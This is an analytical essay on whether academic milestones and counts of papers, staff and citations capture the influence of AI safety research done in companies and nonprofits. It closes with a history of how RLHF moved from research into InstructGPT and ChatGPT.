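# Academic milestones as a measure of influence for research fields built in companies and nonprofits

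## What academic milestones are and why they are used to judge a field

An academic milestone is a dated sign that a research field has standing in universities, such as its first workshop, its own conference or journal, a faculty post, a degree course or a textbook. People who fund or join young fields use these milestones to judge how far a field has come. They also look at how long older fields took to reach them to guess when money spent on a new field will pay off. This kind of spending is called field-building, which means putting money or effort into a field's people, organizations and venues instead of into a single research result.

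A lot of effort has gone into building the field of AI safety, which studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Much of its research happens in companies, in nonprofits and on internet forums, which don't appoint professors or design degrees. It is therefore unclear how much we can learn about the field from the usual academic milestones.

### The usual milestones

Every milestone costs somebody something. What people infer from it depends mostly on how much it costs and for how long.

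| Milestone | What somebody has to commit | What people take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| First workshop | A room and a day or two, often beside a larger conference | Enough researchers are interested to meet |
| Recurring conference | Organizers and reviewers, every year | New work keeps arriving |
| Journal | Editors, reviewers and a publisher | Researchers share standards for judging each other's papers |
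| Faculty post | A salary that may run for decades, in a department that could have hired someone else | A university expects the subject to last |
| Degree course | Teaching time and a place in the curriculum | Students want the subject and staff know how to teach it |
| Textbook | Years of an author's work | Specialists agree on what a beginner should learn |

The right-hand column gives the conventional interpretation of each milestone, and each can be wrong. Philanthropists also use most of these milestones as tools for building fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the history of several young fields. It concluded that most of the obvious methods of building a field have been tried and often work. For academic fields, these methods include workshops,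 conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and centers. A funder can therefore create a milestone by paying for it. When a donor pays for a post, the donor takes most of the risk on the subject, so the post is weaker evidence of what the university thinks than one the department funds itself.

### The assumed chain from milestones to influence

Academic milestones are used to judge a field because they are expected to lead to influence outside it. Venues and academic posts give researchers places to publish and work. Professors and courses then train students, the students produce results, and those results eventually change what people outside the field do.

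According to Muehlhauser, bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, followed this order fairly closely in the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation and other donors supported the Hastings Center, which began in 1969 and soon published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Early staff there wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard textbook. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were the available experts, and they shaped early laws and rulings. They also shaped medical training. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did, and instructors already had the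 bioethicists' textbook to teach from.

Muehlhauser warns that this summary may be substantially wrong, and he thinks the funders "got lucky" in how much their early efforts changed. Baker, a historian he quotes, attributes much of the result to the American Medical Association, which had declined for decades to make authoritative statements on ethics, so legislators and judges looked elsewhere. In Britain and the Netherlands, the medical societies kept their authority. The Dutch medical association negotiated euthanasia practice with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a part in any major decision. If Baker is right, the centers and the textbook prepared American bioethicists to answer ethical questions, but their influence also depended on legislators and judges needing answers from outside the medical profession.

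Influence means a change in what others do because of a field's work. In AI safety, AI developers may change how they train, test or release a model, legislators and regulators may write different rules, and researchers elsewhere may take up a method or a question. One kind of influence can occur without the others. Other researchers may cite a paper thousands of times without any developer changing what it does, and an unpublished memo may lead a developer to change a product.

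An observer who relies on milestones can therefore go wrong in two ways. The first is missed influence, in which a field changes practice or policy before it reaches academic milestones, or without ever reaching them. For example, a company's researchers might find a better way to train a model, and their colleagues might use it in the next release without anyone publishing a paper or gaining a faculty post. The second is the empty milestone, in which a field reaches academic milestones but little changes in practice or policy. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety*, an online forum post, gave a hypothetical example, with no actual case behind it. The commenter suspected that a university given money for a professorship in AGI safety (the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities) would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing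 and add the new label to press releases and CVs.

### Alignment, interpretability and the places that house them

The branches of AI safety that matter most here are alignment and interpretability. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Interpretability research aims to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and its "mechanistic" subfield tries to reverse-engineer those workings piece by piece.

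Both have a presence in universities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, founded a center for human-compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. But according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, AI companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work of making models safe, because they have more resources than universities and move faster. The companies include frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general AI models. The nonprofits include METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which do safety research outside the companies' commercial constraints. Donors concerned about the risks of advanced AI provide much of the funding for such nonprofits.

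Publication habits also differ. Researchers across machine learning post preprints, papers they make public before or without peer review. Some alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new authors must earn the trust of existing members.

### Predicting a field's progress from older fields

Using old fields to estimate when a new one will pay off rests on a respectable idea about forecasting. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. One consequence is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. For example, a building is finished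 on time only if deliveries arrive on schedule, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and nothing else goes wrong. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people judge that combined chance poorly. Kahneman and Tversky advised forecasters to ask how long similar projects usually take.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the advice into a procedure for large construction projects called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects (the reference class), finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

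Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's example of a team in Israel that was writing a new school curriculum. Its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, was then asked to recall comparable teams. He said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside guess away. They wanted it pulled towards the class average, and pulled harder the less such guesses had predicted in the past. In symbols, the corrected estimate is

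$$m + r(g - m)$$

where $m$ is the class average, $g$ is the intuitive guess, and $r$ runs from 0, if guesses predict nothing, to 1, if they predict perfectly. Take the midpoints of the curriculum figures, 8.5 years for the class and 2 years for the guess, and suppose that $r$ is 0.2. The corrected estimate is $8.5 + 0.2 \times (2 - 8.5) = 7.2$ years. That is for a team that finishes at all, and the 40 percent that never did need separate treatment.

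Schools rarely used the finished curriculum. The reference class gave a good forecast of when the team would finish, but no information about whether anyone would want the result, because nobody had asked the expert about that. Similarly, a record of how long past fields took to get a journal doesn't show whether anyone will want a new field's research.

Choosing a reference class is another difficulty. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek describes the general problem: one can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Many philosophers had treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it too, so a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by switching interpretations.

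Alignment illustrates the difficulty of choosing a reference class because it fits two. It is a young academic field with philanthropic backers, like bioethics, where journals and institutes came before court rulings. It is also an engineering specialty inside a fast-moving industry, which puts it with industrial research, whose results may reach a product without first appearing in a journal. Kahneman and Tversky saw a trade-off in this choice: a broad class gives a better estimate of the distribution but may lump together cases too different to compare. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class gets harder for new and unfamiliar technologies.

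Muehlhauser chose historical cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good sources on their history were available. The second criterion is sensible when time is short, but it probably biases the selection towards fields that became established, since those are the ones people write histories of.

### Milestones as evidence that field-building works

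In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an April 2026 career review from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Aaron Gertler uses academic milestones to argue that field-building works. He observes that AI safety barely existed as a field before 2017 and that its research now regularly appears in top AI journals and at major conferences like NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning meetings. He also notes that public figures have voiced concern, that governments have set up bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and that over 60 percent of respondents to a survey named a field-building project among the main factors in how they chose their path.

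The conference papers are an academic milestone. A new government institute is closer to influence, although its existence alone does not show whose work prompted it. The survey is about careers, so it measures neither milestones nor influence. Gertler also grants that some of the growth came from the surge of interest in AI that followed large language models. That surge would have brought more safety papers to NeurIPS even without any spending on field-building. The conference papers are therefore decent evidence that the field has grown, but much weaker evidence of why it grew or what the growth has changed.

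Funders do not always rely on academic milestones. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey in which her team asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent listed at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The most common answer, at 25 percent, was a university student group, which would not appear on a list of faculty posts or journals. The survey measured influence on careers, which is closer to the purpose of the grants than academic milestones are. But the respondents were already working on such risks or relatively likely to, so the results do not show how many would have taken this path without the programs.

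### The objection to dating payoffs by milestones, and the reply

One objection is that milestones are the wrong thing to date. The lags measured in older fields (the time from a starting point, such as a first grant, to some form of influence) come largely from cases in which ideas had to pass through universities to reach anyone. An alignment researcher at a frontier company may work near the people who train the models, so the research may influence them before the field has journals and professors. A payoff date based on those milestones would then be too late. Where donors have paid for the milestones, the same method can show a payoff that never happened. These errors run in opposite directions, so no fixed correction to the date will remove both.

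No published author appears to have made this objection explicitly about payoff estimates. It is an inference from two separate debates, one about how to build fields and how long that takes, and the other about how much academia contributes to AI safety. In the second debate, a commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* complained that the post counted nine academic contributions over two decades, then mentioned two from a single year that seemed more important and came from the far smaller effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement. That debate is about where good work happens, and nobody in it was estimating a payoff date.

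Defenders of milestones reasonably answer that milestones were always meant to show durability. A company can close a research team at short notice. *Transformer* reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, and that companies including OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A tenured professor is much harder to redirect, and students can keep learning from a textbook after its author's grant has ended. On this view, a first faculty post indicates that a field is becoming less dependent on its first backers, whether or not the field has changed anyone's practice yet.

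The answer is right that a milestone such as a faculty post can be evidence of staying power, but it gives up using the post's date to estimate when influence begins, which is the use the objection attacks. A funder needs to know both. The value of staying power depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, rates a robust AI safety ecosystem in China as more valuable if such AI is far off, partly because building one will probably take a long time. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look most valuable if it is close. A funder who expects very capable AI to take decades can reasonably pay for a professorship that changes nothing for ten years, but one who expects it within five years has little use for that professorship.

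## Where alignment and interpretability research is done, and what each count misses

Universities appear to publish most of the papers on AI safety, but they employ only about a fifth of the people on a 2025 list of technical safety staff. Both counts are sensible, but the first covers papers and the second covers jobs at organizations that the list's compiler recognized as doing safety work. A lot of research shows up in only one of them. Where the research appears to happen therefore depends heavily on what is counted, and one has to know where it happens to judge whether academic milestones come before or after influence.

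### Papers

The count closest to an academic milestone dates from 2026. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability (including explainability), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers under AI safety.

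| Year | Papers on AI safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share grew about 25-fold, but from a base of nine papers, so classifying a few 2019 papers differently would change that multiple a lot. The rise since 2023 is much more reliable because it involves hundreds of papers.

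The compilers also searched the papers' full text for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had ties to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the compilers could retrieve did. The number of such papers rose 30-fold, but their share fell from over half to 16 percent. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to explain the fall. Most of the growth came from researchers with no detected tie to the organizations that had been building the field.

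Most of these researchers are presumably at universities, but the tracked list includes Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the tracked papers do not all come from outside academia. The companies' totals also depend on how papers are assigned. If each paper counts only for the organization that led it, MATS, a mentoring program for new safety researchers, has 48, Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. If a paper counts for every organization with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often seem to join papers that other organizations lead.

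Funders can pay for milestones, so the share of papers they funded matters here. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5 percent of the safety papers. Its grants may have drawn in other researchers indirectly, but they cannot have paid for most of the growth.

Interpretability has the most papers, with 657, followed by methods for training models to be aligned, with 457. Only 55 papers are about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Another 9 are about control, the study of safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them, and 5 are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. These counts don't measure whether anyone used the results.

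The small number of conference papers on the last three subjects is poor evidence that few people work on them. The compilers warn that their method leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports, blog posts, and work that the conferences rejected or never received, and that a large part of safety research appears in those forms. They recommend reading the result as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. On the 2025 staff list, the three largest evaluation organizations, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, employ about 100 people between them. They account for 16 percent of the listed technical staff, while evaluations make up 2 percent of the conference papers. The comparison is rough, since the list puts each organization under a single subject and evaluators may write papers that count as red-teaming. Still, judging evaluations by their conference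 papers would badly underestimate how much work goes into them.

The share looks far lower in a much wider count. The *Research Almanac*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), tracks English-language research on all kinds of AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research.

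The field lacked academic milestones that would have made it easier to count. ETO says there was no authoritative journal to consult and no single AI safety category in the leading research repositories, so it had to write its own definition. That definition covers research that aims to make AI systems work well in actual use while causing as little harm as possible, which includes work on explainability, biased training data and robustness to noisy inputs as well as alignment. Georgetown staff labelled sample articles by this definition, and ETO trained a classifier to reproduce their labels. Research agendas ordinarily don't qualify, and policy research is less likely to, although safety nonprofits commonly produce both.

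ETO's 2 percent and the conferences' 8.3 percent are compatible, mainly because they describe different years. ETO's figure pools six years ending in 2023, while the conference figure is for 2026 alone. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9 percent, which is about half of ETO's share for roughly the same period.

The definitions and the totals differ too. ETO counts subjects such as fairness and explainability as safety research, which the conference classification does not, and this raises safety's share. ETO's total also includes a large amount of applied work, which lowers the share because a paper on reading X-rays, for example, has little reason to discuss alignment. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10 percent of all English-language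 AI research.

ETO's update also allows a newer estimate of the share of articles that are about safety. If 200,000 articles are 10 percent of the total, the total is about 2 million. ETO's latest data include 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. The safety share for 2019 to 2024 would then be just under 3 percent. Rounding in these percentages may explain some or all of the apparent rise from 2 percent.

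A broad definition of safety changes which organizations appear to lead the field. Eight of the ten organizations with the most safety articles in ETO's data are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588. The top ten companies include Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Making sure a car's vision system works in rain is a real safety problem and fits ETO's definition, but it has little to do with whether a very capable model pursues what its developers intend. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* named data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable research clusters in an earlier edition of the data. ETO acknowledges that readers with a narrower idea of safety may have a different body of research in mind.

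### Staff

A count of staff can include engineers who never publish, whom a count of papers misses. The 2025 list was meant to cover every organization doing technical safety research. Its compiler found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's full-time equivalents (FTEs) from its website. The list has 68 active organizations with 620 FTEs in technical work. A separate list covers 45 governance, policy and advocacy organizations with 489 FTEs.

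The technical groups that are clearly part of a university have about 130 FTEs, or 21 percent. They range in size from Stanford's Center for AI Safety, with 20, to a single professor, and include a student team at Harvard. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85, and the UK's AI Security Institute has 50. Most of the rest are at nonprofits and start-ups.

The total contains at least one error. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research programs, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Removing the duplicate lowers the total to 610 or 580, depending on which entry is right. Either correction hardly changes the universities' share.

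A commenter who does technical safety research at a university raised a deeper objection. He argued that the list counts only people at AI safety organizations, and so greatly understates how many people work on AI safety. Some researchers spend nearly all their time on the subject without calling themselves safety researchers or belonging to a safety group. Others work on it part-time, such as a language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods. The compiler agreed with the main point. There is also some overcounting. An employee of a Cambridge center, counted as 25 people on the governance list, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. The first commenter expected undercounting to be the larger error. That seems right for universities, where a professor can take up alignment without founding an organization that a web search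 would find.

Counts can miss much of the research done in China. The technical list's only group at a Chinese university is at Peking University and has 10 FTEs. In ETO's data, 12 percent of safety articles have an author from a Chinese organization, and Tsinghua, which isn't on the technical list, ranks second in the world by number of articles. ETO's broad definition explains some of the difference, but ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so its figure may be too low.

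The companies' numbers are even less reliable. When another commenter was surprised at how few safety researchers the list showed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the compiler explained that one approach had been to estimate how many people their research agendas and outputs would require. A team that publishes little would therefore look small. A staff count should be the one method that includes unpublished work, but this one relied partly on publications for the companies, where unpublished work is most common.

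In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people at the leading AI companies focus on safety (Olson, March 2026). *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives her total as about 373 people, about 200 of them at OpenAI, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 list had 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 10 in governance, and six months of hiring probably explains little of that gap. As Mentat points out, the column's figure comes without a definition of safety work, so it may include jobs that the list's compiler would have excluded. If Olson's total is even roughly right, though, the companies employ more safety staff than all the listed university groups put together.

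### Citations and unpublished work

A third approach is to look at whose papers other researchers cite. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the paper and its citations among the institutions according to how many of the authors worked at each. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half the citations.

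Across all generative AI research, the six universities produced 3,578 papers by this measure, averaging 22 citations each, while the five companies produced 1,527, averaging 78. OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. Citations also depend on topic, but after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for that, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent.

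Citations reflect influence better than the measures discussed so far, because they show that other researchers noticed a piece of work. But they don't show that a developer changed anything, and they favour famous laboratories whose models are already widely studied. Strauss and colleagues add that citations don't account for originality, and that universities often establish the concepts that companies then refine.

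The data also have large gaps. OpenAlex, the open database that supplied most of the papers, contained none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect those from the company's website. The dataset is also missing an OpenAI paper on how the company used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer) to make its language models follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI work in the dataset, so its omission hides a large part of the company's influence on other researchers. The study excluded nonprofits, so METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research appear only where their staff wrote with someone at one of the 11 institutions.

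These methods all capture little of the work that companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They mention two possible reasons. The company may be holding papers back from competitors, and it has changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, a commercial product. In either case, its researchers' influence on what it builds could stay the same or even increase while they publish less. But publications would also fall if the company had simply cut its research.

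The unpublished work is probably not a random sample either. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to study or publicize findings that could hurt their products, such as evidence that a chatbot is addictive. Four percent of the company papers covered high-risk areas like persuasion, misinformation and medical use, compared with 6 percent of the university papers. These figures don't show whether the companies neglected these subjects or studied them privately. Even the share of published company research that concerns safety may mean little. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calls its measurement accurate but the connection to the thing of interest dubious.

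### How the method decides which sector looks largest

| Count | How universities appear | What mostly drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Probably dominant: 84 percent of safety papers in 2026 had no tracked organization or funder behind them | Preprints, reports, forum posts, unpublished company work |
| ETO's articles | Dominant: eight of the top ten organizations are universities or public institutes | Research agendas, much policy work, articles only in Chinese, unpublished company work |
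| Staff list | About 21 percent of technical staff | Academics without a safety label, company teams that publish little |
| Strauss and colleagues' papers and citations | Two thirds of the safety papers, but fewer citations than the leading companies | All nonprofits, most universities, unpublished company work |

Conference counts favour universities because doctoral students need accepted papers to graduate and professors need them for promotion. A nonprofit that wants to warn a government about a dangerous model can instead publish a report the same week. Lists of organizations favour nonprofits, which usually state their purpose and name their staff on their websites. Citation counts favour a few companies with well-known models.

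The choice of method also changes when the field seems to have taken off. The staff list shows the number of technical organizations and people growing quickly from about 2020. Safety was still only 1 percent of conference papers in 2022, and the largest jump came between 2023 and 2024. The same compiler's estimates of technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to about 600, while safety papers at the conferences rose from 48 to 744. Dedicated organizations were hiring well before safety papers became common at the main conferences. Someone calculating a lag could therefore measure from 2020 or from 2024, which is a large difference given how fast AI changes.

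### How much universities contributed

The amount of work doesn't measure its value, and a few dozen dedicated people may have achieved more than thousands of academics working on neighbouring problems. The most explicit attempt to settle this is a 2020 forum post, the one whose list of nine academic contributions drew a complaint in the comments. It argued that academia's contribution to alignment was probably at least of the same order as the dedicated groups', because academia is so large that even a tiny relevant fraction of it amounts to a lot of work.

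The post began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimated the share of their work that helps with alignment by accident or as a by-product:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

Here $C$ is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and $CS$ is the part of that work that also helps with present-day safety. $S$ is the share of AI work that aims directly at present-day safety, and $SL$ is the part of that work that carries over to the long-term problem of aligning much more capable systems. The post multiplied the result by the number of academics and then discounted it by 80 percent, so five units of this incidental work counted as much as one unit of deliberate work.

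For example, take 90,000 academics and suppose, with invented values, that 90 percent of their work is on capabilities, 5 percent of that capabilities work helps with present-day safety, 3 percent of all their work is directly on present-day safety, and 10 percent of all present-day safety work carries over. $SR$ is then 0.75 percent, or 675 people, and the discount reduces them to the equivalent of 135. For comparison, a review of the dedicated field's work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. The result is proportional to $SL$, so if only 1 percent of present-day safety work carries over, the 135 become about 14.

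The post expresses confidence that the contribution was notable, but little confidence in the numbers. It also leaves out much that would strengthen academia's case, such as senior researchers, government funding, and influence on students and policy. A later estimate of the technical safety workforce, from 2022, shows how much the count depends on the method. Two of its three methods relied on lists of organizations and gave averages of 196 and 267 people. The third adapted the 2020 model, so it included academics in neighbouring areas, and gave 580, with a range from 125 to 1,848.

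In the leading reply, a commenter accepted the argument's structure but disputed the discount. He thought dedicated groups had done something like 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. He believed that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. With the invented figures above, the other 30 percent would be worth as much as the work of 47 dedicated researchers. Spread over 675 academics, that implies a discount of about 93 percent.

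The 70 percent is one person's impression, and it contradicts the post less than it seems to. A contribution of 30 percent is of the same order as one of 70 percent, which is roughly what the post claimed. Both sides were also comparing dedicated work with other work, and the post defined dedicated work by its purpose, not by where it was done. Its author guessed that perhaps a third of dedicated work took place at universities. If that third was as valuable as the rest, and the remaining 30 percent was all academic, universities housed about half of the valuable work even by the critic's figure. So the 70 percent supports funding people deliberately working on alignment, but it gives little reason to prefer those outside universities.

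Other commenters raised objections that a better discount would not fix. One said that mainstream research usually advances capabilities too, and perhaps more than it advances safety. The same commenter doubted that formal methods, which prove that a program meets a specification, could help much yet, because nobody can write down a specification for "is aligned". Another said that over 90 percent of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work mechanistically. He named only one real exception, the "Circuits" work at OpenAI, which traced how individual neurons and connections combine to produce a model's behaviour. If he was right, a count of explainability papers in 2020 would have shown universities leading while a company was doing the most relevant work. The 2026 conference count puts explainability in a separate class, which should keep much of that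 literature out of its 657 interpretability papers, though its compilers admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

Later data support one of the post's predictions, that ordinary academic incentives would produce more and more safety work, possibly enough to outstrip the dedicated groups. At the conferences this has happened in volume, since 804 of the 954 papers checked in 2026 had no detected link to a tracked group or funder. It is as hard to say now as it was in 2020 whether this work has also outstripped the dedicated groups in value. The conference count's compilers considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judged this poorly and that human judgments could contradict each other. The post had asked for anything that could replace headcount as a measure of productivity on the real problem. Citations are the most readily available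 substitute, but they mostly show which papers other researchers read.

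## How research inside companies reaches products

A safety technique can move from research to product quickly when one company employs the researchers, owns the model and decides what to release. The researchers can try the technique on the model that customers will use, and they only have to persuade colleagues that it is worth adopting. RLHF moved into products this way between 2017 and 2022 and became a standard part of how companies train chatbots, though much of the thinking behind it came from universities. Mechanistic interpretability developed largely in the same companies. It now has its own workshops and many conference papers, but its researchers and critics still disagree about how useful it is.

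### How RLHF works

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't write down exactly what makes it good. A person looks at two outputs, $a$ and $b$, and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each output a score $r$. They adjust the reward model until the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$$

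predicts people's choices as well as possible. Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If $a$ scores one point more than $b$, its chance is 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

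During fitting, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. Suppose $a$ scores two points higher than $b$. The penalty is 0.13 if the person picks $a$ and 2.13 if they pick $b$, so confident mistakes change the scores most.

In the last step, developers train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could, but it only approximates their preferences. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) warns that developers can train a model too much on an approximate reward, so they need to limit how far this training changes the model.

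### From video clips to ChatGPT

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could teach complex behaviour with little human effort. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of people's time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. The researchers hoped that communicating human goals to AI systems in this way would help with misaligned objectives, so RLHF had a safety purpose from early on.

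The work on language models then happened mostly inside OpenAI. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls trying a prototype in mid-2017 that didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018. A larger team completed its first project in 2019, and a follow-up paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and that work grew into a separate team. Christiano judges that his original schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

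OpenAI's product InstructGPT is a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked the models' answers. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the language model further. They had about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the last stage, which needed no new human labels.

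The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 percent of the time, give or take 3 points. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain the theory of gravity, because it predicts what would come next on a web page. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures of what they saw.

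OpenAI had a large supply of prompts from its own customers, an advantage few universities could match. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, to compare with InstructGPT. Against the same baseline, InstructGPT won 73 percent of comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 models won about 30 and 27 percent. OpenAI attributed the gap to the public collections, which it said consist mostly of academic tasks that don't represent what its customers ask for. The setup favoured InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers and its contractors did the rating. The result is therefore better evidence of which model would make a good product than of which method is better in general.

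The researchers also had to limit the technique's drawbacks. RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that people are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at tasks they care about. The extra training used less than 2 percent as much computing power and data as the original training.

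On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default in its API, the service that lets other developers use its models. It described this as the first time its alignment research had reached its product. But the date when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first reached a product depends on how the term is defined. An earlier InstructGPT had been available since January 2021, but Ouyang and colleagues explain that the early versions learned only from human demonstrations. The models that became the default in 2022 used the same human feedback data as the models in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, with a slightly different training method. According to commenters on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a later model called text-davinci-002 learned by imitating the outputs that reviewers had rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, which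 came out a few days before ChatGPT, was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. On a strict definition, RLHF may not have reached a default product until November 2022.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) says it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, plus new conversation data. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which they called the fastest growth of any consumer application.

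### Academic milestones before and after the product

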